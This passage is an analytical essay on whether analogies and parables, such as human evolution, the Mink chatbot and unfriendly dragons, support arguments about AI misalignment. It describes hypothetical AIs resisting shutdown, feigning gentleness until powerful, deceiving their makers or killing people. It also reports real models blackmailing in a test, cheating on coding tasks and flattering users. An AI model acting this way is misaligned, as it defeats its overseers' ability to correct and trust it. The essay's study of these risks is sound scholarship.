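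This gives the argument the vertical connection that Bartha's test requires. In the source, selection acted on what our ancestors did. Several different motives would have led to much the same behavior on the savannah, so selection could not favor the motive of spreading genes in particular. Later the surroundings changed, and the motives people had began to lead to behavior that did not spread their genes. Likewise, training acts on behavior, different goals can earn the same score, and AI systems meet situations that were not in their training.

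Soares adds that human abilities extended to new problems in a way that human motives did not. Humans could reach the moon without many generations of selection for better rocket engineers, because abilities that selection had favored for other reasons also worked for that task. But while clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, they are not eager to replace their appetites with calculations about genes.

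He uses this to answer people who find it reassuring that language models do well on moral questions. Chimps learn from human cues more easily than squirrels do, but if we made both species much more intelligent, we would have no reason to expect chimps to be more eager than squirrels to replace their hunger with reasoning about genetic fitness. Understanding a goal is different from having it. Humans are good evidence of this, because biologists understand inclusive genetic fitness very well and still don't live by it.

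The book puts more weight on how hard human tastes would have been to predict. Its fourth chapter begins with two aliens, Klurl and Trapaucius, who look at apes on the savannah and try to work out what they will become. In another example, an alien knows that our ancestors needed energy-rich food and predicts that we will love bear fat with honey and salt flakes, but people eat ice cream instead. According to *And it was surprisingly good*, a post by someone who had prepared the dish, the intended lesson is that we may know exactly how developers trained an AI and still not know what it will want.

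Simplicia replies that sensible aliens could have predicted that civilized humans would care about sex, sugar and fun. Both sides may be right. A defender of the book, commenting on economist Robin Hanson's blog Overcoming Bias, takes it to claim only that nobody can reliably predict the details. Aliens could have foreseen that we would like sweet and fatty food without foreseeing ice cream. Whether a forecast that general would be good enough for AI depends on how much harm the unforeseen details could do.

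In his Astral Codex Ten review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Scott Alexander recounts their stories about Mink, an imaginary chatbot trained to keep users chatting. In the simplest version, Mink becomes superintelligent and cages people so that they will chat with it all day and act delighted. In the next, it prefers artificial chat partners, as some men prefer anime characters to real women, and kills everyone. In another, it likes strings of nonsense best because they trigger its sense of an engaging chat more strongly than any real chat does, much as opioids affect people. In the last, it comes to prefer angry partners for no reason anyone could have guessed, a, outcome compared to the peacock's tail. The stories illustrate the kinds of surprise Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, but their only evidence comes from the real cases used as comparisons,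 which are the men's preferences, opioids and peacocks' tails.

### The argument underneath

Some defenders think evolution is just one instance of a more general pattern. Hanson, a critic, states the general claim in *If Anything Changes, All Value Dies?* (2025) that knowing how selection or training shaped a mind tells you little about what it will want in other circumstances. Doomimir puts it in machine learning terms. The training task was to spread genes in the ancestral environment, and the search method was to try small mutations and recombinations. The first general intelligence this search found did not keep doing the task in the modern world.

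The core of this is that low error in training does not determine how a system behaves in new conditions. A small example proves it. Suppose we want a program to return whatever number we give it, and we train it on only two inputs, 0 and 1. The intended rule is

f(x) = x

but this rule fits both examples equally well, for any number c we like:

g(x) = x + c · x(x − 1)

The extra term is zero at x = 0 and at x = 1, so the training error is zero for every value of c. At x = 10 the intended rule gives 10 and the other rule gives 10 + 90c, which is 100 if c is 1 and −80 if c is −1. Adding more examples doesn't remove the problem, because we can always add a term that is zero at every training input and nowhere else.

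Norton would call this the covering fact. It holds for brains and neural networks, and we can prove it without mentioning either. But it does not tell us which of the many rules that fit the examples a real training process will find. Doomimir considers the shortest program that correctly does modular arithmetic, the kind we use on a clock face, for all numbers up to a googol (a 1 followed by a hundred zeros). He guesses that it would also work for larger numbers, even though a vast number of other programs are right up to a googol and wrong beyond it. How a learned rule performs in new conditions depends on those conditions, the training examples and the search method together.

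The algebra shows that a system can go wrong outside its training, but not how often this happens. The human case adds something the algebra could not, a single observation of what an actual search produced when the product was a general intelligence.

### Can, probably, almost certainly

Writers use this observation to support three claims: that a trained mind *can* lack the goal its trainers selected for, that it *probably* will, and that it *almost certainly* will.

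If humans really did fail to get the motive that selection favored, which some people dispute, then human evolution shows that rewarding something can produce a mind that doesn't pursue it. That one case would refute what Doomimir calls the naïve mirroring expectation, the belief that rewarding something always produces a mind that pursues it. Someone could reply that the belief holds for gradient descent and fails only for natural selection, but the AI agent that ignored the moved coin is a counterexample to that too. Even Simplicia calls the mirroring expectation "a really dumb idea." The 2019 paper on learned optimization claimed only that the evolutionary example shows such a mismatch can happen.

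One case does not establish "probably" without help. An old formula of Pierre-Simon Laplace shows how much help it needs. Suppose that before looking we consider every possible rate of failure equally likely, and that we then observe s failures in n cases. The chance of failure in the next case is

(s + 1) / (n + 2)

This formula puts the probability of failure at 1/2 with no cases and 2/3 after one failure in one case. Most of the 2/3 comes from the starting assumption, though the figure may look high enough to justify "probably." Someone who began by thinking failure unlikely could reasonably still think so after that one case. Under the same formula, reaching 95 percent would take 18 failures in a row, and reaching 99 percent would take 98.

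The formula also assumes that, before seeing the results, we would have no reason to expect different things of human evolution and AI training. Statisticians call this exchangeability. A commenter on one of Yudkowsky's early posts, *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, suggested that exchangeability is what justifies any forecast from similar past cases, and found such forecasts hard to justify for rare and complicated events. That difficulty applies here, because the emergence of a general intelligence is extremely rare and complicated.

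Doomimir mentions attempts to breed insects for smaller populations, which produced insects that ate larvae instead of breeding less. Selecting the hens that laid the most eggs in a coop produced aggressive hens that stopped their neighbors from laying as many. Simplicia mentions loyal dogs and meaty livestock, where breeders got roughly what they wanted. The record is mixed if we count every case of selection, but if we count only those that produced a general intelligence, it consists of one bad case. Neither count gives a high probability, and someone who already has a conclusion in mind can pick the count that suits it.

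Soares thinks failure is at least probable. He expects alignment to fail "by default," and one of his reasons does not depend on the comparison with apes. Many different tasks teach an AI the same lessons about how to think accurately, because those lessons have a simple logical structure, as arithmetic does. He compares this to a well that systems slide into from many starting points. But an AI can think accurately while pursuing almost any goal, and he sees no equally strong pull toward the goals its makers prefer. He imagines a company called OpenMind whose AI lets its operators remove it from every game they test it in. Once it becomes much more capable, it works out that being shut down would interfere with whatever it wants, and it stops letting them remove it.

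If this argument is right, it supports "probably" much better than the single case of evolution does. Its doubtful step is the claim that nothing pushes a system toward the goals its makers want. Training does push a system toward behavior that its makers reward, and the disagreement is about how much this shapes its goals. Simplicia thinks training can shape them closely, because developers can supply billions of examples of what they want, whereas evolution selected only for survival and reproduction.

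"By default" also allows that people could change the outcome. Soares regards alignment as a fairly normal scientific problem, of a kind humanity has solved before, and says he is pessimistic largely because almost nobody works on the parts he considers hardest. Evolution cannot be evidence for that part of his pessimism, which concerns what researchers choose to study.

Yudkowsky and Soares make the "almost certainly" claim in the book. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, quotes their thesis that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die." Alexander guesses that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where both men work, puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 95 to 99 percent. Kraus adds that Yudkowsky once put a journalist's chance of dying because of AI at 99.5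 percent.

Alexander thinks the book explains remarkably well how an AI could end up misaligned, and he calls evolution its central metaphor. But he puts the chance of catastrophe below 25 percent. He and Yudkowsky know the same facts about human beings, so something else must explain the gap between their estimates.

Some of it comes from the further steps between a misaligned AI and the end of the world, since the AI would also have to defeat us. Some of it comes from how exact an AI's goals have to be. Doomimir supposes that a good future requires getting 100 bits of information right, as if someone had to guess the results of 100 coin tosses. The chance of doing that at random is

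1 / 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1 / 10³⁰

He grants that training does better than random guessing, but thinks the chance of success is still almost zero. On this view, not knowing what an AI will want is nearly as bad as knowing it will want the wrong thing. He compares the task to recovering Shakespeare's lost plays with a program that imitates the surviving ones. Simplicia asks how much it would matter if the reconstruction were only approximately right. Human evolution doesn't show how close an AI's goals must be to ours for things to go well, so it can't settle this question.

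Evolution is only part of Yudkowsky and Soares's case. *Human Values Are Contingent*, also in the online supplement, refers to "many different lines of evidence" that alignment is difficult. They also think researchers could make the problem more solvable if they had many decades and unlimited attempts. That is a fair way to argue, but the other lines of evidence then have to justify the step from "can" to "almost certainly."

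### Yudkowsky's own standard

Yudkowsky had strict views about analogies long before the book. In two 2008 blog posts, he attacked people who expected a neural network to be intelligent because the brain is also a large, highly connected network. In *Surface Analogies and Deep Causes*, he wrote that no law requires two things that share one property to share any other. He recommended asking how a thing works inside rather than what it resembles. A computer chip has beads of solder and an abacus has beads, but that is not why the chip can add. Someone who had never heard of an abacus could still understand the designers' explanation of how the chip adds.

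The other post, *Failure By Analogy*, applies the same test to the Wright brothers. They could have explained to someone who had never seen a bird that a moving wing pushes air downward and that this holds the machine up. The builders of flapping machines could say only that birds flap and birds fly. The post also proposes asking how shocked we could justifiably be if an argument's conclusion turned out to be false. An astronomer could justifiably be shocked if Mercury suddenly moved out to the orbit of Mars, but someone who expected house prices to keep rising because they had not fallen for twenty years could not justifiably be shocked if they fell.

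The evolution argument's claim that a trained mind *can* lack its trainers' goal passes these tests easily, because two lines of algebra make the main point to a reader who has never heard of natural selection. To his credit, Soares tries to pass the same test for "probably" with his argument about the well. If that argument succeeds, we no longer need the example of evolution, and if it fails, evolution is only a single case. If developers built a superintelligence and it wanted what they had trained it to want, a person who had relied on evolution alone would have less reason to be shocked than the house buyer, who at least had twenty years of prices.

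Yudkowsky also wrote in 2008 that one difference in internal structure can cancel any number of similarities. Taken literally, this would rule out the evolution argument, because he and Soares now call gradient descent and natural selection "importantly different" and recommend using even narrow biological analogies with care. It would also rule out nearly every useful analogy in science. Bartha gives a better version, in which a difference counts against an analogy only if the connection in the source case depends on the feature that differs.

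Hanson made a similar point at the time. In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* (2008), he observed that a hammer and a mask may have similar texture and color. The resemblance is superficial if we want to know how hard they are to carry around, but central if we want to hang them on a wall. We therefore have to know the question before we can call a similarity deep.

A defender can reply that the 2008 posts were mostly about people who expected a complicated machine to work. Yudkowsky wrote that analogies become less reliable as the conditions for success become narrower, and many things have to go right at once for a machine to fly. Predicting failure is much easier. This is a good reply if only a tiny range of goals would count as success, but Doomimir and Simplicia disagree about whether the range is that small.

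The book's supplement also contains an analogy that Yudkowsky and Soares reject. Some people hope that since evolution made humans kind, training may make AI kind. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that human kindness grew out of particular circumstances. Our ancestors lived in groups and needed allies. They probably guessed what others were feeling by using their own similar brains as a model, which may be why we wince when somebody else drops a rock on their toe. Their genomes could hold only limited information, and real friendliness was simpler to encode than a complete guide to faking it. An AI has none of this history, and Yudkowsky and Soares compare expecting it to be kind anyway to expecting a robot arm to be full of blood.

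Trusting evolution for the bad news and not for the good could be consistent, because the two conclusions may depend on different features of evolution. Kindness may depend on details of primate life that AI training lacks, while the gap between what selection favored and what humans want may depend only on the fact that selection acts on behavior. But they would still have to show that the gap did not depend on details too. The limited genome they use to explain friendship might also help explain why selection built in crude drives like hunger, and our ancestors had no concept of a gene for selection to work with.

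Yudkowsky mocked neural networks in 2008, writing that expecting one to think was like building a computer in the shape of a little person and hoping it would walk. Neural networks did much better than he expected, and engineers now build the most capable AI systems out of them. He was right that a resemblance to the brain did not prove that they would work, but he mistakenly treated a bad argument for a conclusion as a reason to think the conclusion false. Critics of the evolution parable could make the same mistake, because an AI might be misaligned even if the comparison with evolution is worthless.

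## The view that parables explain and do not argue

A writer who admits that a comparison is poor evidence can still defend it as a teaching aid. On this view, the reasons for worrying about AI come from other arguments and the story only makes them easier to understand, so a critic who lists differences between AI and the owl in Bostrom's sparrow parable has missed the point. One reader discussing the parable online objected that engineers make an AI from scratch, so if all goes well it will be "born tamed," unlike an owl. Another replied that no analogy is perfect and that this one still got the main point across.

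The defense is right that many differences between a parable and AI don't matter. If a teacher compares electric current to water in a pipe, the fact that a cut wire doesn't drip is no objection. But a parable that only explains gives us no extra reason to believe its conclusion, so we need to find the argument it illustrates and check that the argument is just as convincing without the story. Philosophers who study thought experiments have two ways of doing this.

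### Turning the knobs

Daniel Dennett introduced the term "intuition pump" in 1980, in a reply to fellow philosopher John Searle. Searle had imagined himself in a locked room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and passes back answers as good as a native speaker's, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle concluded that a computer does not understand a language merely because it runs the right program. Dennett replied that the story gives people a strong intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese, but does not prove it.

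Dennett did not mean "intuition pump" purely as an insult. Philosophers have used intuition pumps since Plato, and he thought the good ones direct attention to what matters. To tell good ones from bad, he recommended a test he credited to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. The test is to "turn the knobs" on the story, changing one detail at a time to see whether the intuition survives. If it disappears, the next question is whether that detail should have mattered.

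One can vary the speed of Searle's Chinese room, for example. A man leafing through rulebooks might need several lifetimes to answer one question. If a machine with as many parts as a brain follows the same rules fast enough to hold a conversation, some people feel much less sure that nothing in it understands Chinese, although Searle's conclusion was supposed to hold at any speed. Searle himself was unmoved. The test doesn't settle who is right, but it can show that an intuition depends on a detail the official argument never mentions.

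### Deleting the story

John Norton, who advised looking for the fact behind an analogy, similarly holds that a thought experiment is an argument in story form, with colorful details that don't affect the conclusion. If he is right, we can remove the story, list the remaining premises, and ask what supports each one.

A famous example from Galileo survives this very well. Suppose that heavier bodies fall faster, as Aristotle's followers believed, and tie a light stone to a heavy one. The pair weighs more than the heavy stone alone, so it should fall faster. But the light stone is slower and should hold the heavy one back, so the pair should also fall more slowly. Write v(w) for the speed of a body of weight w, and h and l for the weights of the two stones:

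v(h + l) > v(h), because heavier bodies fall faster

v(h + l) < v(h), because a slower body holds back a faster one

Both lines can't be true. Nobody needs to picture the stones to see the contradiction, though picturing them makes it much easier to find.

Deleting the story also exposes a premise that is easy to miss. To conclude that all bodies fall at the same speed, we also have to assume that nothing except weight could affect the speed. That is false in air, where a crumpled sheet of paper falls faster than a flat one.

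The philosopher James Robert Brown disagrees with Norton's thesis. He thinks a few thought experiments let us grasp a law of nature directly, without inferring it from premises. People who defend parables as explanations can make a weaker claim that is compatible with Norton's thesis, which is that readers would never have noticed the premise without the story.

### The dragons

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's parables shows what the two tests can do. It answers people who hope that AI abilities will increase slowly enough for us to learn how to control them. In the online supplement to their book, they imagine somebody trying to enslave unfriendly dragons. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) quotes the ending, in which it makes little difference whether the dragons grow up quickly or slowly, because once they are mature "they will all look at each other and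 nod and then roast you."

The obvious detail to vary first is how fast the dragons grow. Whether they take a week or three hundred years, they burn their captors if nothing else changes, so the intuition survives. But the story also fixes many other details. The dragons are unfriendly from the start, slavery gives them a grudge, and they seem to mature together. In another version, one dragon matures ten years before the others and attacks. If it can burn the whole country, this warning comes too late, but if it can burn only a barn, the keepers learn something important while the rest are still the size of dogs. The keepers might also use their three hundred years to breed from the gentlest hatchlings, as people bred dogs from wolves, and then slow growth looks much better than fast growth. The original intuition returns if the young dragons understand their situation and pretend to be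 gentle until they are grown. People who disagree about AI disagree about which of these versions is realistic, and the parable includes no reason for preferring its own.

Without the story, the argument looks like this:

1. AI systems will eventually be able to overpower us.
2. Unless somebody changes their aims before then, they will act in ways that kill us.
3. Nothing we learn while they are weak will help us change their aims.
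4. So they will kill us, whether they become powerful quickly or slowly.

The conclusion follows, but it depends almost entirely on the third premise. People who welcome slow progress do so because they expect to learn something useful along the way. If we assume that nothing they learn will help, extra time is worthless. Barnett and colleagues object that dragons don't exist, so we have no basis for knowing whether the speed of their growth affects how safe anyone could make them. This seems right, because a dragon has only the properties its author gives it, whereas a story about elephants or nuclear reactors would have to fit some facts, including ones the writer might find inconvenient.

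The parable works better as an explanation than as an argument. It shows that slow progress is not safe in itself, because time helps only if people use it to change what happens at the end. We can learn this from the story without believing anything about dragons.

It also makes Yudkowsky and Soares's position sound more extreme than it is. In *Do you see alignment as all-or-nothing?*, another page of the supplement, they accept that researchers can find out "all sorts of details" about weak AIs. They claim that many critical differences will remain between AIs weak enough to study safely and the first ones powerful enough to make a failure permanent. Even in a mature science, they write, it would be very hard to deal with all of these differences in advance, and the study of AI is nowhere near mature. The third premise then becomes the claim that what we learn will not be *enough*.

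This version is easier to believe, but it no longer makes speed irrelevant, because if researchers can deal with some of the differences, more time should let them deal with more. Yet *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, also in the supplement, repeats the moral of the dragon parable, that speed doesn't affect the outcome, and treats a possible sudden jump only as a reason to act soon. Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably reply that a few more years or decades of the current kind of research would still be far from enough.

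*Will there be warning shots?* also offers facts. It compares AI companies with NASA after the 1967 fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers understood the spacecraft well enough to trace the fire to a probable cause, a wire with worn insulation near a leaky coolant line, in a cabin filled with pure oxygen. Six of the seven later Apollo missions sent to land on the moon succeeded. When an AI misbehaves, by contrast, its developers retrain it until the behavior becomes rare, without discovering what went wrong inside it. Barnett and colleagues find the same practice reassuring. They point out that OpenAI's models became far more controllable between GPT-1 and GPT-5 because the company released them, observed problems and fixed those problems in later versions. The two sides disagree about whether patching without understanding will keep working as AI becomes more powerful, and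 the dragon parable doesn't help settle that question.

### Whether readers get the point

If parables are for explaining, we should ask how well they explain. It is discouraging that the acquaintances missed the point of Bostrom's sparrows, but this is only an anecdote, and they might have misunderstood a plain statement of the same idea too. Their reaction is still a useful warning to writers, because a fable's moral can seem obvious to anyone who already knows it.

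Reviewers of Yudkowsky and Soares's book also knew the arguments beforehand, so they can't easily tell how its parables would strike a newcomer. Transformer's *Book Review* finds that the parables opening the chapters often convey the point effectively but are needlessly self-referential. One includes an assurance that nothing like this ever happened, "it being just a parable." Barnett and colleagues, who know the subject well, complain that so much allegory makes the premises hard to identify.

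A comparison explains more when readers can see how the source works. Yudkowsky and Soares use nuclear fission to explain a threshold effect, in which a small, smooth change in a cause produces a very large change in the result. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which may split further atoms. Let k be the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in the next round. Then

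neutrons after n rounds = neutrons at the start × kⁿ

Suppose a chain reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons, and each round multiplies their number by k on average. If k is 0.99, there will almost certainly be none left after a thousand rounds. If k is 1.01, there will be about 21 million. The neutrons are the same in both cases, and adding a little more uranium is enough to raise k from 0.99 to 1.01.

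This calculation explains why gradual improvement in AI need not have gradual consequences, but it does not show whether AI has a threshold of this kind or where it might be. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI probably has one, partly because human brains are much like chimpanzee brains but three or four times larger. They call this "ultimately just a guess" and say their case doesn't depend on it. This is a good use of an explanatory comparison because readers can distinguish the explanation from the conjecture about AI.

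### Crime as a beast or a virus

People who defend parables as mere explanation also assume that readers can take an idea from a story and then judge that idea on grounds other than the story. Psychologists have tested something close to this by changing a metaphor in a short text and asking readers what they would do about the problem the text describes.

*Metaphors We Think With* (Thibodeau and Boroditsky, 2011) reported five experiments about crime in a fictional city called Addison. The researchers first asked 28 people how to deal with a literal wild beast or a literal virus in a city. Everyone who imagined the beast wanted to catch it and then cage or kill it, while everyone who imagined the virus wanted to find its source and stop it from spreading. In the first main experiment, 485 students read a paragraph that described crime either as a wild beast preying on Addison or as a virus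 infecting it, with the same crime statistics in both versions. Students who read about the beast were more inclined to recommend catching and jailing criminals, and those who read about the virus were more inclined to recommend reducing poverty and improving education.

The other four experiments took place online, with 347, 312, 185 and 190 participants. In the second, a single word, "beast" or "virus," was enough to produce a difference. In the third, participants gave a synonym for one of these words and then read a report without the metaphor. The difference disappeared, so the word alone did not explain it. In the fourth, participants chose which aspect of Addison's problem to investigate further, and they tended to choose one that fitted the metaphor. In the fifth, the metaphor came in the last sentence instead of the first and had no effect. Parables usually come at the start of a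 text, as Bostrom's sparrows do, but the fifth result is weak evidence about placement because it relies on comparing two separate experiments of modest size.

When Thibodeau and Boroditsky asked which part of the report had influenced them most, participants generally ignored the metaphor and pointed to the statistics. *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning* (2013) describes a later series in which participants chose from a list of policies. The metaphor still influenced their choices, though very few thought it had played an important part. If people read parables in the same way, a writer can't make a story harmless by labeling it an illustration. The story may make readers more confident in the conclusion, even if they sincerely credit the argument.

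But Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014) could not find the effect. In *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, they pointed out that the original design had no neutral version, so nobody could tell whether the beast drew people toward policing or the virus drew them away from it. They added a version that called crime a "problem." They also wrote versions of the Addison report without the other phrases that suit a beast or a virus, such as "defense systems have weakened." Their first experiment was in Dutch and about a real Dutch city, and the other three were in the United States. In the first two, they recorded people's preferences before and after reading. In the third, they dropped the earlier questions in case these had influenced the answers.

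The metaphor made no detectable difference in any of the four experiments. Reading about crime made people favor enforcement more, whichever word the text used. Each of the first three experiments had about a 95 percent chance of detecting a medium-sized effect but less than a 30 percent chance of detecting a small one. Steen and colleagues calculated that they would need at least 967 participants for an 80 percent chance of detecting a small effect, so they made the fourth experiment large enough to look for one.

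*Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape* (2015), the original researchers' response, used three preliminary surveys and two new experiments. It reported that general opinion about crime had shifted but that the metaphors still influenced people's reasoning. A one-word metaphor probably has a small effect, or one that depends on the wording and the audience. The 2011 paper's claim that a metaphor can divide people more than party politics does looks too strong. None of the experiments used a parable about AI. A chapter-long story could have more influence than a single word, or it could have less, because readers can see that it is a story and be on their guard. The experiments also measured which policies people preferred, not whether they had understood anything, so they are better evidence about persuasion than about explanation.

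### How comparisons enter policy

Comparisons can affect policy even if they don't sway ordinary readers. Maas (2023), in *AI is Like…*, collects 55 analogies for AI, from brains and aliens to electricity and nuclear weapons, and describes five ways analogies can influence a technology. They can affect what engineers build, how academics study its effects, which problems reach the political agenda, which remedies policymakers consider, and how legislatures and courts treat it. For example, the US military described the internet as "cyberspace," a domain of conflict like land or sea. Maas thinks this helped expand the military's role in computer security and supported the creation of US Cyber Command.

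A historical case like this can't easily show that the metaphor changed the outcome. The armed forces may have wanted the larger role anyway and welcomed a word that suited it. Maas also warns against exaggerating the influence of metaphors, noting that in the 2011 crime study most people favored law and order even after reading a description of crime as a virus.

The influence is clearest in law, where a comparison can be part of the official reason for a decision and could decide who pays. American law protects online services from liability for content that their users post. If a court likens a chatbot to a search engine, its maker may have some of that protection. If the court decides that the chatbot creates its own content, the maker may be liable for false or unlawful statements. Artists suing the makers of image generators have called these systems collage tools that store compressed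 copies of their work. Some people on the other side compare them to an inspector who measures artworks, which suggests that training does not infringe copyright.

Maas recommends asking what each comparison emphasizes, what it hides and which others are available, rather than searching for the correct one. Maas also suggests that a metaphor cannot really be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That may be true when a comparison helps an official decide which agency should deal with a new product. But if an official hears about the dragons and concludes that slowing AI down would achieve nothing, the official has accepted a claim about AI that could be false.

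## The view that parables should give way to direct argument

In *Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies*, Matthew Barnett (2024) argues that people constantly mistake illustrations for arguments and should argue about AI itself instead. An official who gives up on slowing AI down after hearing the dragon parable has made this mistake. Barnett later co-wrote the essay that criticized that parable.

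### Barnett's complaints

Barnett collected ten comparisons from people who discuss AI risk. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likened AI to a superior alien species that we invite to be our slaves. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, likened an AI takeover to a nuclear war, which everybody loses. Another comparison was "AI risk is like Terminator!", though the writer who supplied it replied that it is hardly an analogy, since the film is literally about an AI that turns on people. Barnett accepts that such comparisons can explain an idea, but he objects that people treat them as arguments, and often intend them that way, although they establish almost nothing about how real AI systems work.

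He also thinks they suggest a detailed model of AI where nobody has one. Yudkowsky's entry on the list is that the AI is an unseen actress and the chatbot is a character she is playing for now. Anyone who accepts this also accepts that there is somebody behind the chatbot, that she has aims of her own, and that she may drop the part. Researchers might find that all of this is true, but the metaphor is no evidence for any of it. Russell was more careful and said only that AI was "sort of like" the aliens.

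Barnett also complains that writers choose comparisons for the impression they make. On a podcast, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra compared training an AI to raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when small but maul you when grown. Barnett asks why she didn't choose a golden retriever. He grants that the chimpanzee comparison shows that misalignment is possible, but sees no reason to think it shows how likely misalignment is any better than the retriever comparison would.

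A little arithmetic supports him. Suppose that ten source cases resemble AI about equally well and that b of them end badly. If a writer picks one of the ten at random, then

chance of hearing a bad ending = b/10

so a bad ending is some evidence that b is large. But if the writer goes looking for a bad ending, the chance of hearing one is 1 whenever b is at least 1. The listener then learns only that b isn't zero, which is to say that a bad ending is possible. Barnett's remedy is to search for every relevant case, however it came out, and work out how often things went wrong. This is good advice, though people will still disagree about which cases are relevant.

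*The Perils of Parables*, a critical blog post about the online forum LessWrong, also objects that posts there often open with a story and state the principle only at the end. Readers then derive the principle from a story they have already enjoyed, and enjoying a story involves suspending disbelief. Writers could easily fix this by stating the claim first. The fifth experiment on crime metaphors is weak evidence that this would help, since a metaphor at the end of the text had no effect.

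### Whether anyone can do without analogies

In his post, Barnett also predicts that AIs will be "born directly into our society," that people will shape them to fill human-sized gaps in it, and that hundreds of millions of us will have AI friends. One reader objected that this is an analogy too. Children are born into a society and grow up among its members, and the passage is reassuring largely because we know how most children turn out. It would be alarming if it instead described incomprehensible minds that had studied countless examples of people manipulating each other and would be everywhere, offering friendship.

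Barnett replied that he had presented the passage as a deliberately evocative picture, not an argument, and he added a paragraph to make this clearer. His reply answers the charge of inconsistency, but the picture may still sway his readers if metaphors can influence people who believe they are relying on the facts.

The same reader thought an open comparison was better than a hidden one. If someone says that AI is like a child, anyone can reply that children inherit human instincts and AI does not. When only the choice of verbs implies the comparison, critics have to notice it before they can answer it.

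Barnett called his picture a "straightforward extrapolation of current trends." David Manheim, who also replied to him, saw no explicit model or concrete prediction behind the phrase and called this "reasoning by analogy with extra steps." He was right that extrapolation has the form of an analogy, with today's AI systems as the source and future ones as the target. The inference is good only if whatever makes today's systems behave well is still present in future ones. Direct argument about future AI therefore needs the same checks as a parable, although its source is much closer to its target.

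Another reader rejected the question of whether AI is more like aliens, animals or today's chatbots, because a comparison only has to support the particular point it is used to make. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaken strings, and the comparison works even though a string can tie up a parcel and a field can't. Bartha's test has the same consequence. But this doesn't justify every comparison on Barnett's list. Cotra's point was that a gentle upbringing may not produce a gentle adult, and AI may well differ from chimpanzees in ways that matter to that point.

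Some readers feared that a rule against analogies would make it harder to think about anything new. One argued that even a mild social norm could do this, because people tend to abandon a form of argument if they have to justify using it every time. Barnett, however, allows analogies that explain a concept or convey how somebody sees a problem, and asks only that arguments not depend on them.

The technical vocabulary of AI shows how a field can meet this request. "Neural," "reward" and "attention" all began as comparisons with living things. In reinforcement learning, which trains an AI by trial and error, a reward is now a number that the training program computes. The program adjusts the network so that high numbers become more common. The word is still a metaphor, but someone who knows the definition doesn't need to infer anything from how people feel about rewards.

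Where no such definition exists yet, the most practical approach seems to be Chris Leong's suggestion that writers offer a rival analogy alongside their own and explain which is better, or where AI falls between the two. For example, a chimpanzee raised in a house may become dangerous because nobody bred its ancestors to live with people, and kindness doesn't remove what it inherited. Retrievers are usually gentle because breeders chose gentle dogs for many generations. Developers also select AI systems for pleasant behavior, as Barnett pointed out, which is a critical difference between AI and the chimpanzee. But dog breeders started with a social animal whose instincts they could recognize, and they have never had to worry that retrievers would outwit them. If the gentleness of dogs depends on those facts, the retriever is a poor guide too. Comparing the two cases lets researchers investigate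 whether selecting for pleasant behavior produces pleasant motives in something that didn't start out as an animal.

### The charge that the theory makes no predictions

In November 2025 Barnett and two colleagues made similar complaints about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The three founded Mechanize, which builds simulated tasks for AI systems to practice on, so their business depends on AI development continuing. This is a reason to check their arguments carefully, as we would check those of Yudkowsky and Soares, who have a book to sell, but it does not make the arguments wrong.

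They observe that the book's main chapter on misalignment spends about 800 words on a dialogue between aliens and over 1,400 on the imaginary chatbot Mink, and contains almost no research on real systems. They want a theory that has some evidence behind it and makes predictions about weaker systems, and they call a theory without such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable." They agree that it would be unreasonable to demand evidence from an existing hostile superintelligence. They compare the book's method to theology because it involves long reasoning about ideal, immensely powerful beings, ambiguous stories to explain concepts, and a choice between success and total extinction.

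The word counts prove little, since Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence elsewhere. Their online supplement lists six kinds of misbehavior by real AI models, including blackmail in a test, cheating on coding tasks and extreme flattery. They write that these cases look just as their theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also blackmail, cheat and flatter, so the cases fit a theory of human drives better.

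The rules of probability limit what both sides can claim here. Let T be the theory and E the observation that AI models misbehave in these ways. Then

P(T) = P(T given E) × P(E) + P(T given not E) × P(not E)

Our present confidence in the theory is an average of the confidence we would have after each possible observation, so if seeing the misbehavior should raise our confidence, not seeing it should lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that we start at 50 percent and think the misbehavior is 90 percent likely if the theory is true and 60 percent likely if it is false. Seeing the misbehavior raises our confidence to 60 percent, and not seeing it would have lowered it to 20 percent. So if the six cases support the theory, their absence would have counted against it, and the theory is testable after all. If Yudkowsky and Soares would have been just as confident without the six cases, as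 one critic suspects, then the cases are not their reasons for believing the theory.

Barnett and colleagues call the theory unfalsifiable, yet they also think it "would most naturally predict" that we would catch today's AIs plotting to kill everyone, which they say rarely if ever happens. If the theory does predict this, then evidence can count against it, and it is not unfalsifiable. Their better objection is that Yudkowsky and Soares explain each surprise after it happens. They did not anticipate language models, or that it would be easy to make such capable systems behave in a friendly way, but afterward they maintained that their theory had allowed for this all along. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer the objection by publishing in advance how the next models should behave if the theory is right and how they should behave if it is wrong. They would also need to define "alien" beforehand,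 because at present each side can classify an incident to suit itself.

When a reader who liked the essay by Barnett and colleagues reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum in January 2026, defenders of the case for doom replied that logical reasoning can justify concern without an experiment. Some dangers may appear only in systems capable enough to deceive their makers, in which case everyone should expect weaker systems to behave well. Another reader found the danger convincing but the book's argument for it weak, and wished the critics had answered a better one. This reader argued that an AI's goals need not be alien to be dangerous, since one superintelligent human with selfish goals could also be a disaster. That argument avoids the dispute about whether blackmail is human or alien, but it differs from the one Yudkowsky and Soares made.

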